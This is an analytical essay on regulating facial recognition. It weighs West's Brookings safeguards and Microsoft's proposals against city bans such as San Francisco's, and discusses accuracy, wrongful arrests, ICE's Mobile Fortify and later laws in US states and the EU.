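The bill had support from people usually wary of regulation. Daniel Castro, who had argued that states should not limit when police use the technology, called it "a welcome addition to the debate" in a statement from ITIF (2019). The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced and died there, according to LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019).

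### Microsoft's proposals and its money

Smith had presented a full set of legislative proposals at the 2018 event, and Microsoft's blog post of the same day details them. West's paper overlaps with them but is stricter in some places and weaker in others.

| Subject | West, 2019 | Microsoft, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Time limits, length not stated | No limit |
| Sharing | Only with a clear rationale | Left for later |
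| Consent | Opt-in for marketing | Implied when a person enters past a notice |
| Accuracy | Mandatory standards, no figure | No minimum; companies must allow independent tests |
| Human review | Only in certification | Required before decisions with serious consequences |
| Police tracking | No warrant rule | Court order, except in emergencies |

Microsoft's consent rule would treat a shopper who walks past a sign as having agreed to let the store recognize her, but West would still require the store to ask before using her face to sell her things.

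Microsoft was more specific than West about testing. It wanted the law to make companies that sell facial recognition online give independent testers a technical connection to the software. Smith noted that some companies had not submitted their algorithms to NIST, and a legal duty would have closed that gap. To improve accuracy, he preferred to rely on informed customers to choose the more accurate products, and to consider stronger rules if that had not worked in a couple of years. This might reduce errors that cost the buyer money, but it is less likely to help someone the police wrongly stop, because that person is not the customer.

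Microsoft (2018) also adopted six principles for its own business: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Four commit Microsoft itself, but on accountability and on notice and consent it promised only to encourage or help its customers to behave well. West asked Smith whether such restraint could last when a competitor would take the business Microsoft refused. Smith answered that this was why he wanted a law that applied to everyone.

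West's recommendations give some reason to believe Brookings's statement that Microsoft's donations did not influence the paper's findings. At the 2018 event, West asked Smith about limits on reuse, limits on storage time and a minimum level of accuracy, and Smith did not commit Microsoft to any of them as a rule for facial recognition. Ten months later, West recommended a version of all three. He also left out the court-order requirement that Microsoft wanted, which he probably would have included if he were trying to please a donor.

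But funding can also affect which options researchers take seriously, and the paper alone is not enough to rule that out. West and Microsoft both assumed that companies would keep selling facial recognition and governments would keep buying it, which suited Microsoft. The ACLU of Washington's *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018) rejected that assumption within a week of Smith's speech.

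## The case for bans and where it parts from West's

In May 2019, five months after Smith's speech, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The Board of Supervisors approved the ordinance by eight votes to one. *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) states in its findings that the technology's threat to civil rights and civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

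### What San Francisco banned, and who followed

Under the ordinance, no city department could obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition, or any information that came from it. There were three main exceptions:

- The district attorney and the sheriff could use it in investigations and prosecutions if they certified in writing that they needed it.
- Federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port fell outside the ban.
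- A department that received or used a facial recognition result unintentionally did not break the law, as long as it had not asked for the result and logged it in an annual report.

The ordinance also did not restrict private use. Mehrotra (2019) noted in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* that companies and residents could still run facial recognition cameras and share the recordings with investigators.

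The ban takes up one short subsection. For license plate readers, body cameras and other surveillance tools, the supervisors chose safeguards much like West's. Each department had to write a policy on storage, sharing and training, get the board's approval, and report every year on how it used the tool. So the supervisors trusted safeguards in general, but they thought facial recognition was too dangerous for safeguards to be enough. The ban changed little for the police at the time, because they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*.

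Oakland, Berkeley and the Boston suburbs of Somerville and Brookline had passed bans by the end of 2019, and Boston followed in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that September by restricting private businesses as well. San Diego adopted only a moratorium, a three-year halt on police use that began in January 2020.

Unlike a ban, a moratorium assumes that rules could eventually make the technology acceptable. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, asked the House oversight committee for a halt in policing, education, employment and other sensitive areas until researchers had studied the risks and adequate regulations were in place (Whittaker, 2020). Her proposed moratorium was broader than most of the bans because it would have covered companies too. She also wanted the research to allow for the conclusion that the technology should not be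 used.

Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, helped draft San Francisco's ban, and the ACLU and nearly 70 other groups asked Congress for a moratorium on government use of facial recognition.

West mentioned both camps at the start of his 2019 Brookings paper but didn't argue against either at length. He described the first camp as wanting a ban "until we have a better understanding of its ramifications", which is a moratorium. That description leaves out people who thought they already understood the ramifications well enough to want a permanent ban.

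### Why Hartzog and Selinger reject safeguards

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, were the best known of the people who wanted a ban. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they called facial recognition "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented".

Hartzog explained in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine* that faces are hard to hide and a camera can read them from far away, unlike fingerprints. Governments already hold names and faces together in driver's license records, so a city with cameras can start identifying everyone on its streets without collecting anything new from them. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) added that US authorities had never before had such a powerful way to monitor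 citizens.

Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless uses make people accept the technology, and that US laws speed up the slide toward mass surveillance. On this view, West's safeguards would make things worse, because well-run airport gates and clearly marked stores would get people used to being recognized. Hartzog had already concluded in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government* that regulation "cannot adequately protect citizens".

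The claim that facial recognition is unique is probably too strong. In his January 2021 Brookings article on the Capitol rioters, West treated it as one of many ways to identify them. Investigators could also use phone locations, text messages, bank transfers and Airbnb bookings, and many rioters had posted pictures of themselves. One suspect was surprised to be found so quickly, because his picture of Speaker Pelosi's office had been online for only an hour. But facial recognition is harder to avoid than phone tracking, since a person can leave a phone at home.

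The evidence on habit is mixed. Support for the technology rose by six points between 2019 and 2025 in Morning Consult's polls, which fits the argument. But more than a billion phones probably had some form of facial recognition by 2020, and cities kept passing bans. People can evidently like unlocking their phones with facial recognition and still not want the police to use it to search for them.

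### ITIF's case against bans

ITIF thought the critics were exaggerating. In *National Review*, its president, Robert Atkinson, accused the ACLU and others of conjuring a dystopia to win support for complete bans. Castro (2019), in *Facial Recognition Bans Handcuff Law Enforcement*, argued that bans only delay the benefits of new technologies. He also rejected comparisons with China because Americans have constitutional protections that the Chinese lack.

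Without the software, police still have to identify suspects, and people are often bad at recognizing strangers, particularly those of another race. Castro's best argument, made at the same hearing where Whittaker testified, is that humans are often more biased than computers at this task (Castro, 2020). In an ITIF (2019) statement, the president of the National Police Foundation said that officers without the software spend precious time sorting through data by hand.

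This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the software with perfect accuracy. It is less helpful for judging actual investigations, because police usually use the software alongside human judgment, not in place of it. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* argues that the combination is worse than eyewitnesses alone.

ITIF's *Banning Facial Recognition Will Not Advance Efforts at Police Reform* (2020) was less careful. It described most concerns as "hypothetical" and the benefits to police as well proven. By then police had arrested at least three people after false matches, although the cases were not yet well known. The benefits it listed, such as solving crimes and finding witnesses, are things police use the software for, not measures of how many more crimes they solve with it.

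ITIF also warned that a ban would make it harder to blur faces in police video before releasing it. But blurring requires only face detection, which Castro himself had told Congress was different from recognition. San Francisco's definition covers software that helps identify or verify a person, so its ban should not affect blurring.

Castro's better example was the iPhone. San Francisco discovered that it had accidentally banned city employees' phones, which could unlock by recognizing the owner's face. This was a real drafting mistake, but the Board of Supervisors later fixed it by rewording the ban rather than repealing it.

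ITIF also wanted some rules. Castro asked Congress to set accuracy standards for software that federal agencies buy, with separate figures by age, race and gender. ITIF (2020) told California legislators that it supported warrants for long-term tracking, which were not among West's ten actions. But Castro was more protective of business than West. He wanted a federal privacy law that would override state laws, treat faces like any other biometric data, and give individuals no right to sue. West wanted rules specific to facial recognition and penalties for companies whose products gave biased results.

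### Does better accuracy reduce the harm?

West and Castro both wanted more accurate software, but supporters of bans disagreed among themselves about whether that would help. Stanton and Feldstein (2019), in *San Francisco Is The First City In The World To Restrict Government*, welcomed the city's ban, but their objection was to the technology "in its current form", largely because its errors fall hardest on vulnerable groups. Better software would weaken that objection. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, had the opposite worry and told Mehrotra that the technology would "get too good". Hartzog held both views, and Whittaker quoted him as saying the technology is "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

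These are different harms, and they respond differently to accuracy. Fewer false matches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but tracking works the other way. Suppose a camera recognizes a certain person with probability *p* each time she passes one. If the cameras' misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* cameras records her is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each camera has only a 30 percent chance of recognizing a person who passes it, ten cameras will recognize her at least once about 97 percent of the time. A network can therefore follow people fairly well even if each camera usually misses them. False matches spoil the record by putting people in places they never went. West wanted accuracy standards to protect innocent suspects, but those standards would also make a record of people's movements more reliable.

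Whittaker gave a good example of a harm that accuracy would not prevent. IBM used footage from New York police cameras to develop software that let officers search for people by skin tone. If the software worked perfectly, it would be a better tool for racial profiling.

Her evidence on errors was less solid. She told Congress that eight police trials in London had an average error rate of 96 percent. That figure is almost certainly the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by whom the software misidentified.

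West's accuracy standards don't address the tracking problem, so he has to rely on his limits on storage and sharing to solve it. Those limits could work, but only if the police follow them.

### Do the police keep to the rules?

The number of known wrongful arrests has grown quickly. FAS counted at least nine by March 2026. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 in April, and the total was 15 by June, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026).

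The April list shows a steadier pattern when sorted by date of arrest, with two arrests in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025. The arrests continued even though the software improved greatly over that period. Police may have run many more searches, so the rate per search could have fallen, but nobody can tell without a national count.

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how such an arrest happens. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a camera image to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with the name and photograph of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. A detective in Montgomery County compared the photographs, thought they showed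 the same woman, and got a warrant. According to the ACLU of Maryland, he did not tell the judge that the name came from facial recognition. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021.

West's ten actions would probably not have helped Williams. The bank had a clear reason to share the image, and even very accurate software can pick out someone who looks like the suspect. San Francisco's ban might not have helped either. The bank's investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her, and the ordinance excuses a department that unknowingly uses a facial recognition result.

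The detective's comparison added very little evidence, though it seemed to confirm the match. Because the software looks for similar faces, anyone it wrongly picks is likely to be a lookalike, who will fool people too. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which police put the software's candidate in a photo lineup and a witness chose that person.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the candidates are guilty, and witnesses pick out a guilty person 80 percent of the time. The odds that the person they pick is guilty are

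(chance of picking a guilty person) / (chance of picking an innocent one)

If witnesses pick an ordinary innocent person 10 percent of the time, the odds are 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. If they pick an innocent lookalike 60 percent of the time, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or about 57 percent, though a jury might hear an equally confident witness in both cases.

This also weakens the common assurance that a human will check every match. FAS points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases, so a human checker may be unable to correct them. Other kinds of evidence are more useful. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but the police did not contact Amazon, according to Biometric Update. A police spokesman disputed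 that the department had made false arrests based on facial recognition.

Defenders of the police can fairly reply that these were failures of investigation, and that 15 known cases in seven years is a small number. The cases also do not prove that police who use facial recognition arrest more innocent people than police who rely only on witnesses. But 15 is a minimum, since the public learned of Kimberlee Williams's case almost five years after her arrest. Many departments had also warned officers that a match was not enough for an arrest. The warnings did not stop these arrests, which is good evidence against relying on general guidance.

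More specific rules may do better. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match, and he sued. Under the 2024 settlement, officers may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has since passed a similar law. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests in Detroit between 2019 and 2023 and none since the settlement. That is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny and cases can take years to emerge.

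Cities have no such control over federal agents. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an agent photograph someone on the street and search for the face among photographs the government took for border checks. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that a match was "definitive" and that agents could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. If so, ICE had abandoned the principle that a match is only a lead.

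Mobile Fortify is also the best evidence for Hartzog and Selinger's prediction, because a system that travelers accepted at the border became a way to identify people on the street. West's rule on sharing would have required a "clear rationale" for that change, which ICE could easily have offered. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) reported that the agency hoped to extend its technology to thousands of police officers. A ban gives a city a simple reason to refuse ICE's tool without having to decide, as it would under safeguards, whether the tool met them.

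### Can people avoid the camera?

West wanted operators to post notices so that people who object "can avoid those areas", but Whittaker told Congress that notice and consent were "not feasible". Many of these areas are hard to avoid, and people who refuse cannot check whether the operator respected their choice. People have even less choice with ICE's Mobile Fortify, since a 2025 Department of Homeland Security privacy document said ICE did not give them an opportunity to decline.

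Notice also doesn't protect people whose faces are already in a database, as Kimberlee Williams's case shows. She never walked past the bank's camera, so the thief would have seen a sign in the branch but she would not have.

Castro also doubted that consent was always practical. He pointed out that groups searching for sex trafficking victims can't ask the victims for permission first. He therefore wanted to require consent only for certain sensitive uses, whereas Whittaker wanted to stop such uses.

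West's proposal has a better defense than the one he gave. In 2018, a landlord in Brooklyn planned to replace the key fobs at Atlantic Plaza Towers with facial recognition. The tenants could hardly avoid their own front door, but they organized and asked a state agency to block the plan. They learned of it in advance only because the building was rent-stabilized and the landlord needed the agency's approval. A duty to announce a system before installing it, unlike a sign beside a working camera, would give more people the chance to object beforehand.

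Consent is also more realistic when a company wants to use its own customers' faces. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without permission, which makes something like West's opt-in rule enforceable. Castro complained that the law had produced a surge of class actions and led some companies to block Illinois residents from their products. Whittaker wanted more states to copy the law and extend it to government.

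### What lawmakers have done since

Both approaches have spread. By Yu and Wessler's count, more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions had banned police use of facial recognition by April 2026. San Francisco has kept its ban while loosening other safeguards. A July 2024 copy of the city's Administrative Code still contains the ban but exempts police cameras and drones from the surrounding rules on surveillance technology. This supports the view that a flat ban is harder to weaken than a set of conditions.

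A ban is not hard to evade, though. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which ban police from using facial recognition, had asked neighboring departments to run searches for them.

Virginia passed one of the country's strictest bans in 2021 and decided in 2022 to lift it. *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute republished in the Washington Examiner, called the choice between a ban and unchecked use a false one. It recommended public hearings, limits on databases, a minimum match threshold and a ban on real-time use, which would forbid scanning crowds but let police search for a suspect's face after a crime.

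Virginia's new law sets an accuracy standard, as West had wanted, but the standard is badly incomplete. According to research reported by Biometric Update, the law requires a score of at least 98 percent for true positives in NIST's testing and sets no requirement for false positives. A vendor could meet such a standard by lowering the match threshold, which would produce more false matches.

Maryland passed a law on police use of facial recognition in 2024. The ACLU of Maryland says it asked legislators to specify what investigation must follow a match, and that they did not. Detroit's settlement and Indiana's law at least rule out the weakest form of confirmation.

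The European Union combined a ban with safeguards. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. For these uses, police generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also forbids companies to build face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. West's article after the Capitol riot described Clearview's database but did not suggest any limit on the company.

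Congress has not passed a general law on police use of facial recognition. ICE's use of Mobile Fortify therefore depends mainly on the agency's own policies and on what the courts will allow.
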